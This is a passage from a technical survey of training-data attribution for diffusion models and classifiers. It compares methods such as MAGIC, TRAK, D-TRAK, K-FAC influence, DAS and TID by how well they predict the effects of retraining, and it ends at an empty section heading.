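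MAGIC predicts the effects of removing data far more accurately than earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training images from the CIFAR-10 classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they trained further on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost correctly. Its accuracy fell when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because a linear approximation becomes less accurate for larger changes.

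This is the best evidence that a first-order formula can predict retraining in a deep network, and that much of the trouble with earlier methods came from poor approximations to the derivative. But 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. The effect of removing a typical single image should be easier to predict, since the change is smaller. The effect of removing an exceptional one, like the point 3, might not be. As with random halves, a large error on one image would barely lower the correlation.

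MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an image's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the calculation then leaves out whatever the images contributed during those steps. MAGIC has to replay the original run, so someone outside the company that trained a generator could not use it without the complete training record.

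The amount of computation grows with the number of pictures to explain. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by starting each backward pass from a weighted sum of the gradients for many pictures. The method uses fewer passes than there are pictures and estimates each picture's attribution scores from the combined results. On a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, it worked better than other ways of using the same number of passes.

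Longer training runs are a more serious obstacle. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) sorts the errors of other first-order methods that follow a training run into three kinds. It offers a remedy for the largest, but the error of the algorithm itself depends on the learning rate and the length of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found that length is also a problem for MAGIC when they trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the backward gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 45% of the attribution scores were no longer finite. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one training seed and 0.17 for another, which is no better than chance with the 12 subsets used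 for each.

The method worked well over short stretches of training. In a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four separate 100-step stretches. None of these experiments involved an image generator, but the same problem could arise in diffusion models, which often train for hundreds of thousands of steps.

Even accurate predictions for one training run may be almost useless for another. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text by influence in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into training steps). The correlations between runs were never above 0.09. K and Søgaard also found near-zero correlations when they retrained small classifiers. In Lee and colleagues' runs, broader patterns did carry over, such as which kinds of text contained the most influential blocks.

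Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would estimate the expected effect. If each run's attribution scores are that expected effect plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.09 between runs means that an average over about 43 runs would correlate at 0.9 with the expected effects. Each run takes three to five times the computation of training, so ranking the whole training set for one picture would take the equivalent of 130 to 215 training runs. That is far less than retraining without each image in turn, but still too much for a large generator. Averaging also wouldn't correct the prediction for an image like the point 3, because every run would underestimate its effect.

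## How well do influence functions predict a diffusion model's loss after retraining?

For a diffusion model, the Hessian in the influence function is far too large to store. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 model with 38.3 million parameters. Its Hessian has about 1.5 quadrillion entries, and storing them at four bytes each would take 5,900 terabytes.

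Koh and Liang's method never stores the Hessian, but it repeats a long calculation for every generated picture. This is a serious drawback for diffusion models, because even one gradient of the denoising loss requires averaging over many noise levels and draws of noise. Researchers have therefore looked for a smaller matrix that they can compute once and reuse for every picture.

### Compressing the gradients

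TRAK gets a smaller matrix by compressing the gradients. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. For each training image, they average the loss over several noise levels and draws of noise, take the gradient $g_i$, and multiply it by a random matrix $P$. This leaves a list of only $k$ numbers, $\phi_i=P^\top g_i$. If $k$ is large enough, the dot product of two compressed gradients stays close to that of the originals, up to a constant factor, because the random errors mostly cancel. They compress the gradient of the measurement in the same way to get $\phi$. The attribution score of image $i$ is then

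$$a_i=\phi^\top\left(\sum_n\phi_n\phi_n^\top\right)^{-1}\phi_i$$

The matrix in brackets takes the place of the Hessian. With $k$ at 32,768, a common choice in later work, it needs 4.3 gigabytes.

Georgiev and colleagues wanted to explain individual denoising steps rather than the finished picture. From a half-denoised image, the network can estimate the finished picture in a single evaluation. They measure the model's loss on that estimate at the step's noise level, which lets them link training images to features that form at a particular stage. In one example, they completed a half-finished picture many times with fresh noise and counted how often a classifier recognised a horse. The share rose steeply between steps 650 and 500 (the steps count down from 1,000). Horses began to appear in the highest-ranked training images at around step 575. After step 500, they also appeared in the images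 that TRAK ranked as working against the picture. The researchers' explanation is that by then the picture was certain to contain a horse, so a training image could only push it towards a different horse, perhaps of another colour.

TRAK's LDS was above zero at every stage of generation tested. Pixel similarity was competitive only on CIFAR-10, mainly in the early steps. Removing the training images that TRAK ranked highest also changed the generated images more than removing the most similar ones. But the attribution scores were averaged over up to 100 saved models, which few people have for a large generator.

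*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes mathematically where TRAK loses accuracy. Treating the network as linear causes substantial error, but the estimates still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that distinction. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas the CIFAR-10 diffusion models have more than 700 parameters per training image.

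### A wrong loss that predicts better

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, applied TRAK to finished pictures and found by accident that it worked better with the wrong gradient. They were predicting changes in the denoising loss, so the theory calls for the gradient of that loss. They replaced it with the gradient of the squared size of the network's prediction. Leaving out the averages over noise, the two are

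$$\nabla\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2=2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta, \qquad \nabla\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2=2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta$$

The replacement does not depend on the noise $\epsilon$ that the network was supposed to predict, so it shows which parameter changes would make the prediction larger, but not which would make it more accurate. They called the method D-TRAK and compared it with TRAK on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and horses. The table gives the LDS on generated pictures.

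| Noise levels sampled per image | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Even the gradient of the average predicted pixel did better than the gradient of the true loss, with an LDS of 0.21 at 1,000 noise levels. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of mixtures, multiplying $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$ by $\eta\,\epsilon_\theta-(1-\eta)\,\epsilon$. The true loss corresponds to $\eta=0.5$, which had the lowest LDS, and the LDS rose as $\eta$ moved away from 0.5 in either direction.

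D-TRAK also did better than TRAK on a measure other than the LDS. On CIFAR-2, retraining without the 1,000 images D-TRAK ranked highest changed the generated images by a median pixel distance of 9.0, compared with 5.9 for TRAK's top 1,000.

This result was puzzling because it suggested either that the theory behind influence functions doesn't apply to diffusion models or that TRAK was a poor approximation to it. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the replacement keeps more information about how the prediction depends on the parameters, but they had no satisfactory explanation. According to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), gradients of the standard loss are so noisy that they need extensive averaging. The table partly fits this explanation, since the gap narrows as the number of noise levels rises, but most of the gap remains at 1,000 levels.

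Another possible cause of the improvement is a different curvature estimate. TRAK builds its substitute for the Hessian from the same gradients, so D-TRAK changed this estimate too.

### Linearising the network or the loss

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the correct loss and changed the curvature. To see the difference, consider a network with one parameter and one output $f(\theta)$, which should equal $\epsilon$. The loss is $(\epsilon-f)^2$, and its exact curvature is

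$$2f'^2-2(\epsilon-f)f''$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the first term and drops the second. This treats the network's output as linear in the parameter and leaves the squared error unchanged. The approximation is exact if the output is linear or if the network's predictions are perfect.

TRAK and D-TRAK instead use the squared slope of a loss, which for the denoising loss is $4(\epsilon-f)^2f'^2$. This comes from treating the exponential of the negative loss as a straight line, which is much harder to justify. If the network is linear with a slope of 1, the true curvature is 2 regardless of the prediction error, but the squared slope is 0.04 when the prediction is off by 0.1 and 16 when it is off by 2.

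Using squared slopes also limits how many directions of the matrix can have curvature. Each image supplies one gradient, so there can't be more such directions than images. With CIFAR-2's 5,000 images, at least 27,768 of TRAK's 32,768 directions have no curvature, and the matrix has no inverse until damping adds curvature in those directions. This may be why TRAK and D-TRAK were so sensitive to the amount of damping.

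Computing the Gauss-Newton matrix directly would require a separate gradient for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead add fresh random noise of size 1 to the network's own prediction, treat the result as the target, and compute the gradient of the squared error. Because the errors are independent and equally large on average for every pixel, however well the network predicts, averaging the products of these gradients gives the Gauss-Newton matrix, up to a constant factor.

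### One layer at a time

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it needs a further approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). K-FAC ignores any interaction between layers, which leaves one block of curvature for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for every weight is the product of an input to the layer, $a$, and the gradient at one of its outputs, $b$. The block is therefore an average of products, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of averages:

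$$\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\otimes bb^\top\right]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\left[bb^\top\right]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so its full block has 4.3 billion entries. The two small matrices on the right together have 131,072 entries, and inverting each one separately is enough to invert their Kronecker product.

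The approximation is wrong to the extent that large inputs and large gradients occur together. If $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both 1 for one image and both 9 for another, the average product is 41, but the product of the averages is 25. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in an image, so K-FAC needs extra assumptions for them. One is that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

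EK-FAC corrects K-FAC by keeping its directions but remeasuring the curvature along each one. It improved the LDS in every version that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried, so they used it for their main results under the name K-FAC influence. They also added very little damping ($10^{-8}$).

With K-FAC, the inverse of the curvature matrix takes up 1.57 gigabytes for the CIFAR-10 model instead of thousands of terabytes. Computing the curvature took 35 hours on one A100 graphics card, and computing the gradients of the training images took nearly 6 more. TRAK took about 15 hours in total. Both methods were timed on 200 generated pictures, but K-FAC's 35 hours would be the same for any number of pictures.

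### Stand-ins for the probability of a picture

To predict a change in the log-probability of a picture, an influence function needs its gradient, which is hard to compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues considered three stand-ins:

- the denoising loss on the picture;
- the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a number that the log-probability can never fall below;
- the probability of the exact sequence of half-denoised images that led to the picture, if someone saved it.

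Apart from a constant and the sign, the loss and the ELBO add up the same errors at each noise level, but with different weights. The loss weights all levels equally, whereas the ELBO, with the usual noise schedule, gives the lowest levels tens of times as much weight as the highest. The ELBO therefore mostly measures how well the model restores fine detail.

The log-probability itself can be computed with a deterministic form of generation if pixel values are continuous, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained separate CIFAR-2 models with random fractions added to the whole-number pixel values. With large training sets, the log-probability hardly changes whichever half of the data is left out, so it is of limited use even when a method predicts it well.

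### How close do the predictions come?

The next table shows the LDS for changes in the denoising loss. CLIP similarity ranks training images only by resemblance, and the last column uses the result of one retraining run as the prediction.

| Training data | CLIP similarity | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC influence | One retraining run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
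| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| ArtBench | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

K-FAC influence did best on all three datasets, so the correct loss can beat the wrong one if the curvature approximation is accurate enough. This only partly solves the D-TRAK puzzle, because it doesn't explain why the wrong loss helped TRAK so much.

The figures for TRAK and D-TRAK also depend on using the retrained models to choose the best damping. With the default damping, D-TRAK scored 0.01 or less on all three datasets and TRAK scored between 0.01 and 0.08, while K-FAC influence still reached 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. K-FAC influence therefore works without such tuning, which matters more in practice than its lead in the table.

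Most of the gain over TRAK probably comes from not compressing the gradients at random and from how K-FAC builds its two small matrices. It uses many separate noise draws, so it largely avoids the missing directions even with squared slopes. Replacing squared slopes with the Gauss-Newton matrix contributed less, since the LDS fell only slightly when Mlodozeniec and colleagues used K-FAC with squared slopes.

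A real retraining run (last column) scores badly on ArtBench, mainly because of noise, so the ArtBench result looks excellent beside it, at about 80% of its score. The formula for the expected correlation of one run allows a rough correction. Solving it for $\lambda$, the ratio of seed variance to the variance of the effects, gives the second column below. The third column shows the LDS that a perfect prediction of the average would reach at that $\lambda$.

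| Training data | Estimated $\lambda$ | Perfect prediction | K-FAC influence | K-FAC influence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 1.9 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| ArtBench | 7.7 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

By this estimate, the method's predictions have a correlation of about 0.3 with noise-free retraining on all three datasets. The calculation treats rank correlation as ordinary correlation and assumes that $\lambda$ is the same for every picture, so the figures are approximate.

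If the effects of individual training images are additive, a correlation of 0.3 over random halves of the training data implies the same correlation, across images, between the predicted and actual effects of adding one image to half the data. K-FAC influence would then account for about 9% of the variation in those effects.

The $\lambda$ of 2.8 for CIFAR-10 is close to the 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured for a classifier on the same photographs. By the same reasoning as before, it implies that one image typically changes the loss by about 0.5% of the standard deviation between training seeds. By this measure, the losses of diffusion models are almost as noisy as a classifier's, even though the models may produce very similar images after different training runs.

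### Finding the important images

The next table shows the average increase in loss on a generated picture after Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the images that each method ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Training data and share removed | Random | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, 2% | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |
| CIFAR-2, 10% | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.0037 | 0.0044 |
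| CIFAR-10, 2% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

They conclude that K-FAC influence consistently picks more influential images than the other methods. The CIFAR-10 results don't support that, because D-TRAK did as well or slightly better. The averages come from only five pictures, and their standard errors are about 0.0005 on CIFAR-2 and between 0.0003 and 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. The clearest result is that K-FAC influence beats random removal when 10% of CIFAR-2 is removed.

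A method can do well on this test and still judge single images poorly. Suppose predicted and actual effects are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. The top 2% of images by prediction lie on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so their actual effects average 0.3 times that, or about 0.7 standard deviations. For 1,000 such images, the effects add up to roughly 730 standard deviations, while those of 1,000 random images would typically add up to about 32, in either direction. The group's combined effect would be clear, but more than a fifth of its images would have the opposite effect to the one predicted.

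Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend influence functions for exploring a model's behaviour and choosing training data, but say that copyright cases need more accurate predictions of how much the loss will change after retraining.

Independent evidence from language models supports the first use. *Under the Influence* (2026) filtered training data to control which text was relevant to an output, then tested whether influence functions found that text. Overall they did, and K-FAC was the most consistent of three approximations.

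### Predicted improvements that don't happen

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for random halves of the data and found that the formula often got the direction wrong. It predicted a fall in the loss on a generated picture about as often as a rise. After retraining, the loss nearly always rose, and for three of the lower noise levels on CIFAR-2 it rose every time.

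The even split arises because, at a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training images add up to zero, and so do their predicted removal effects. If the formula predicts that removing one half of the data will raise the loss, it must predict that removing the other half will lower it by the same amount. A first-order formula therefore can't represent the general disadvantage of having less data. In the three-point example, the predicted changes in the output for removing -1, 0 and 3 also cancel out, whereas the exact changes add up to -2.75.

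Part of the rise in loss may come from retraining itself rather than from the missing data. The original model generated the test images, so it probably fits them unusually well, and any new training run would lose that advantage. Consistent with this, removing a random 2% of CIFAR-2 raised the loss by 0.0019, and removing 10% raised it by only 0.0022. Retraining on the complete set with a new seed would show how much of the rise comes from retraining alone.

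This failure doesn't affect the LDS, because adding the same amount to every subset's loss leaves the ranking unchanged. But it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether removing some images would improve a result.

K-FAC influence also tends to predict changes that are too large. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that earlier work on classifiers found predictions that were too small, as in the three-point example for the point 3. They suggest this difference may arise because the curvature is approximate, or because diffusion models learn much the same distribution from different subsets of the data.

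### The wrong measurement again

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a puzzle similar to the one with D-TRAK. The formula for predicting changes in the ELBO uses the gradient of the ELBO, but using the gradient of the ordinary loss instead predicted those changes better.

| LDS for changes in the ELBO | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC influence, gradient of the ELBO | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| K-FAC influence, gradient of the loss | 0.27 | 0.15 |
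| One retraining run | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The same substitution also helped with the log-probability. Unlike D-TRAK, it changes only the measurement, not the curvature or the training images' gradients, so better curvature can't explain the improvement.

They looked for the cause by predicting the loss at each noise level separately. The gradient from a noisier level often predicted the change at a less noisy level as well as that level's own gradient did, and sometimes much better. Gradients from levels 200 to 500 worked well for many other levels. The ELBO depends mostly on the lowest levels, where the formula is least accurate, while the ordinary loss gives more weight to levels where the formula works better. This explains why the substitution helps, but not why the formula is so inaccurate at low noise.

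Removing half the data is a large change for a linear approximation, but its size is unlikely to be the main problem. In a gentler test, all the images were kept and a random half were given half their usual weight in the training loss, which should have made the formula more accurate. Instead, with the correct gradient, the formula failed completely at noise levels up to 200. Gradients from noisier levels did predict the changes, but with the wrong sign. In the retrained models, too, the losses at different noise levels moved in opposite directions.

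The measured effect of an image can therefore depend on the experimenter's choice of stand-in for probability, even when retraining is exact. A picture might become easier to denoise at high noise and harder at low noise, and no single number would describe both changes. Liu and colleagues measure the change in the score instead of the loss.

### Better curvature, or no model at all

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared five versions of the curvature, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, in networks of different depths and widths, and found that the closer the approximation was to the Hessian, the higher the LDS. In the cases where the paper divides the approximation error by step, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for around 60% of the total. But deeper networks had a lower LDS with every version, and even an exact Hessian would give predictions that add up to zero.

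*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, revised in 2026, learns how much each part of the network should count toward the influence estimate. In a Stable Diffusion model adapted to two styles of painting, the LDS varied greatly depending on which layers supplied the gradients, and was highest for some of the layers that rebuild the picture from the network's compressed description. The method gives each group of parameters a weight and adjusts the weights so that the images already at the top of the ranking stand out more. This improved attribution for diffusion models without any retraining. But the method relies on the top of the existing ranking being correct, so it could strengthen a mistake that the original method makes consistently.

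*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence without using the generator. It starts from the same closed-form denoiser as the three-point example, in which nearer training points get more weight, but applies it to small patches instead of whole images. For each patch of a noisy version of the generated picture, the method calculates the weight of every patch in the training set, then adds up the weights of the best-matching patches from each training image. It repeats this at several noise levels and at a lower resolution. Its LDS results came close to those of methods that use the model's gradients.

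A method can therefore reach a similar LDS without any information about the particular model that made the picture. For a dispute about one released generator, an LDS at this level is weak evidence that a method has detected what that generator learned from a given image. The gradients may still contain more than resemblance, since the patch weights come from a theory of how diffusion models generalise, and CLIP similarity does far worse. The LDS also averages over training seeds, which favours methods that predict what a typical model would do.

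## Can the change in the generated picture itself be predicted?

Removing training images can change the picture a model generates without changing the model's loss. In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. A model retrained without the cats would probably turn the same starting noise into a dog, yet the two models might have the same loss, each measured on its own picture.

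Researchers tested whether changes in loss or in noise predictions track changes in the picture itself, using 60 pictures from diffusion models trained on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 images of cars and horses. For each picture, they removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same sampling seed. The pixel distance between the old and new pictures had a correlation of 0.26 with the change in loss and 0.49 with the change in noise predictions. The two pairs with the smallest change in loss were among the five with the largest pixel distance. The change in noise predictions is therefore the better indicator of how much a picture changes, although it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in pixel distance.

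### Comparing the two models' predictions

Lin and colleagues' method, DAS, tries to estimate that change without retraining. Its target is the average squared difference between the noise predictions of the two models:

$$\tau_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(\hat{x}_t,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the generated picture mixed with noise at level $t$. A noise prediction is a rescaled score, so this quantity is the same as Liu and colleagues' difference in scores except for the weight given to each noise level.

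An ordinary influence function would predict no change for any image, because the gradient of this squared difference is zero at the original model. DAS avoids this by applying the linear approximation to the prediction instead of the squared difference. It estimates how removing the image would move the parameters, then how that movement would change the prediction, and squares the result only at the end. At one noise level, this gives

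$$\tau_i\approx\left\|\frac{g(\hat{x})^\top K^{-1}g(x_i)\,r_i}{1-g(x_i)^\top K^{-1}g(x_i)}\right\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the network's prediction, $r_i$ is its error on training image $i$, and $K$ adds up the products of these gradients over the training set and takes the place of the Hessian. The denominator is the leverage correction. In the three-point example, the same calculation gives 8.4 for removing the point 3, which is exact. Without the denominator it gives 0.02, about the same as for the point 0. The paper's own pseudocode leaves the denominator out.

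Lin and colleagues used the LDS to compare DAS with earlier methods, with the denoising loss as the measurement. This is odd, given their objection to the loss. They argue that it makes no difference, because the change in loss and the squared difference in predictions rank retrained models in the same order. However, their argument depends on each retrained model predicting the noise in the generated picture as well as any model could. If that were true, removing data could never raise the loss, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it nearly always does. And if the two measurements always agreed, Lin and colleagues would have had little reason to object to the loss.

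The table gives the LDS on generated pictures. The methods that use gradients use 100 noise levels. The ArtBench models are Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on either 5,000 paintings in two styles or 12,500 paintings in five styles.

| Training data | CLIP similarity | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CelebA, 5,000 faces | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
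| ArtBench, two styles | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| ArtBench, five styles | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

DAS does best on every dataset. It also scores higher than the 0.27 that K-FAC influence reached on CIFAR-2 in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments, but D-TRAK also scored lower in those experiments (0.21) than in these, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

A second test compared 60 generated pictures with the versions produced after retraining without each method's top 1,000 training images. On CIFAR-2, removing the images chosen by DAS changed the pictures most. The pixel distance was 10.6 for DAS, 9.0 for D-TRAK and 5.9 for TRAK, and the median CLIP similarity was 0.71, 0.77 and 0.84, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order on the two-style ArtBench set. This is better evidence than the LDS that DAS finds images that matter to the picture, but each removal took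 away a fifth of the training set.

Squaring also discards the direction of the change. DAS gives a high attribution score to any image whose removal would greatly alter the predictions, whether that image made the picture more likely or less. The scores therefore rank images by strength of influence but don't show what the new picture would look like.

### Using the same noise for both images

Liu and colleagues estimate the difference in scores with a method called TID (Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy). It starts from a similar derivation but simplifies it heavily. A network's output consists of thousands of numbers, and computing a gradient for each would take too long, so TID adds the numbers up and uses the gradient of the sum. The attribution score is

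$$\tau_i\approx\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left[\left(g(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n})^\top G^{-1}g(x_{i,\sigma,n})\right)^2\right]$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the summed output and $G$ is the curvature, approximated layer by layer with K-FAC. Adding up the output loses information. If removing an image made one half of the prediction brighter and the other half darker by the same amount, the sum wouldn't change.

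TID adds the same noise $n$ at the same level $\sigma$ to the generated picture and the training image. A gradient depends on the noise as well as the image, so with separate noise, similar images can have different gradients. TID also rescales the gradients so that images with large gradients don't dominate the ranking, and it leaves out the training error $r_i$ and the leverage correction.

Liu and colleagues tested these choices by retraining on CIFAR-10 with Serrà and colleagues' procedure, which removes the top 2% of training images for 20 pictures at once. The table gives the AUC averaged over four similarity measures, where 0.5 is no better than random removal.

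| Change to TID | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.835 |
| Use the gradient of the denoising loss | 0.757 |
| Give each image separate noise | 0.758 |
| Keep the sizes of the gradients | 0.783 |
| Use Gauss-Newton curvature | 0.792 |
| Use the gradient of the squared output | 0.814 |
| Restore the training error | 0.832 |
| Restore the training error and leverage | 0.838 |

The large drop in the second row seems to support the objection to the loss, but the swap also changes the gradients of the training images. In theory, those should be gradients of the loss whatever is being measured. As with D-TRAK, it is hard to say which change caused the result. The curvature result is also puzzling, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that Gauss-Newton curvature slightly improved the LDS.

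The last two rows show that the missing terms hardly affect which images reach the top 2%. They would still matter for estimating the size of an effect, so without them TID's numbers are useful only for ranking. According to the full derivation, removing an image that the network already fits perfectly changes nothing, yet TID could rank such an image first. The leverage correction matters most when a single image supplies nearly all the support for an answer, as the point 3 does, and a test that removes 1,000 images per picture is unlikely to reveal an error there.

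### A faster copy of the ranking

TID is slow because it has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of pictures. Storing them for CIFAR-10 would take about a petabyte. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second method, TIDE, to imitate TID's rankings. In TIDE, a small additional network turns the generator's internal activations for a noisy picture into a list of 768 numbers. Training adjusts this network until comparing the lists ranks images in nearly the same order as TID does, with mistakes near the top of the ranking counting most.

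TIDE learns only from pairs of training images, but its rankings for generated pictures had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with TID's. Preparing it took 3.8 hours on one H100 graphics card for CIFAR-10 and 10 hours for MS-COCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. It then ranks the whole training set in milliseconds, faster than the generator can make the picture. Each new generator or training set needs its own version.

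The next table uses retraining to compare the methods. DINO, like CLIP, is an image encoder that measures only resemblance. The unlearning method is Serrà and colleagues' own.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unlearning | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
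| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Most of the standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.035, so many of the smaller gaps mean little. On CIFAR-10, TIDE scored slightly higher than the method it imitates. TID's lead over unlearning is clearest on ArtBench. On MS-COCO, where the generator follows a text description, TIDE barely outscored DINO, which doesn't use the generator at all. Some gaps also come from differences in how much data was removed. On ArtBench, CLIP's lists overlapped so much that they covered only 21% of the training set, compared with 29% for TID's.

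Liu and colleagues also report that randomly removing about a third of the data reduced the similarity between old and new pictures by only 2 to 3%, which quantifies Serrà and colleagues' observation that pictures can survive the loss of much of the training set. TID's removals reduced the similarity by 16 to 19%. Shorter lists had less effect. Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 per picture instead of 2% lowered TIDE's AUC from 0.86 to 0.78, though each list still contained 500 images.

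### Matching a style or an object

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* also uses a generator's internal activations, but measures the effect of one feature, such as a style or a kind of object. Its method runs the network twice on the same noisy picture, once with a prompt or label that includes the feature and once with a reference in its place, and records how the activations differ. The differences at successive noise levels form a "response trajectory". The method ranks training images by how well their trajectories match that of the generated picture.

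The paper calls these responses counterfactual, but it changes only the prompt or label and keeps the model the same. It acknowledges that its calculation isn't equivalent to deleting an image and retraining.

Its main test is whether the highest-ranked images show the right kind of thing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 51% of the method's top five images belonged to the right broader category, compared with 45% for D-TRAK, 41% for TRAK and 12% for DAS. But DAS did better than D-TRAK in the retraining tests by Lin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. How well a method finds images of the right category is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds the images whose removal would change the picture.

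The same paper reports a retraining experiment on ArtBench paintings in two styles. Removing every painting in one style raised the denoising error more for other pictures in that style than for pictures in the other style, even after allowing for the effect of removing the same number of paintings at random. This confirms that the paintings in a style, taken together, influence pictures in that style, but it doesn't test the method's ranking.

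### Following the change through generation

Scarvelis and Solomon go further than a ranking and predict how every pixel would change. They treat the training set as a probability distribution $p$ and mix in a small share $\eta$ of another distribution $q$, such as a group of new photographs. The derivative of the ideal score with respect to $\eta$, at $\eta=0$, is

$$\frac{\partial s_t(z)}{\partial\eta}=\frac{q_t(z)}{p_t(z)}\Big[\nabla\log q_t(z)-\nabla\log p_t(z)\Big]$$

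Here $z$ is a noisy image, $s_t$ is the ideal score, and $p_t(z)$ and $q_t(z)$ are the probability densities of $z$ under the two distributions. The two gradients are the scores of those distributions. The bracket is the difference between how the new photographs and the original set would move the noisy image. The ratio in front gives this difference more weight if the noisy image is more likely to have come from the new photographs. A negative $\eta$ approximates removing photographs that are already in the set.

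The formula works better for additions than for large removals. In the three-point example, adding a second copy of 3 corresponds to $\eta = 1/4$. The formula predicts a rise of 0.11 in the output for 2.5, and the exact rise is 0.07. Removing the only copy corresponds to $\eta = -1/2$. The formula predicts a fall of 0.22, but the exact fall is 2.90.

A change in the score moves the picture a little at each step of generation, and each movement affects the steps that follow. Let $v_s$ be the velocity at which a deterministic generator moves the noisy image at time $s$, and let $\psi_s$ be the predicted displacement of that image per unit of $\eta$. The displacement starts at zero and follows

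$$\frac{d\psi_s}{ds}=\frac{\partial v_s}{\partial\eta}+J_s\,\psi_s$$

The first term is the direct effect of the changed score at that moment. The second term carries earlier displacements forward through the matrix $J_s$, which describes how the velocity varies with the image's position. Unrolled differentiation uses the same idea to follow a change through training instead of generation. At the end of generation, $\psi$ is an array the size of the picture, and adding $\eta\psi$ to the original picture gives a prediction of the new one. The equation also holds for generators that add fresh noise between steps, if both models receive the same noise.

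The calculation needs the score at any noisy image, the derivatives of that score with respect to the image, and the photographs in question. It doesn't use the network's weights. It doesn't need the rest of the training set either, because the score also determines $p_t$. A photographer could therefore test their own work on a generator with secret training data, but not through a website that returns only finished pictures. The calculation takes about as long as generating a picture and computing its log-probability. However, the formula describes how an ideal score would respond to new data, and a real network may respond differently.

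### Predicted and actual changes in pixels

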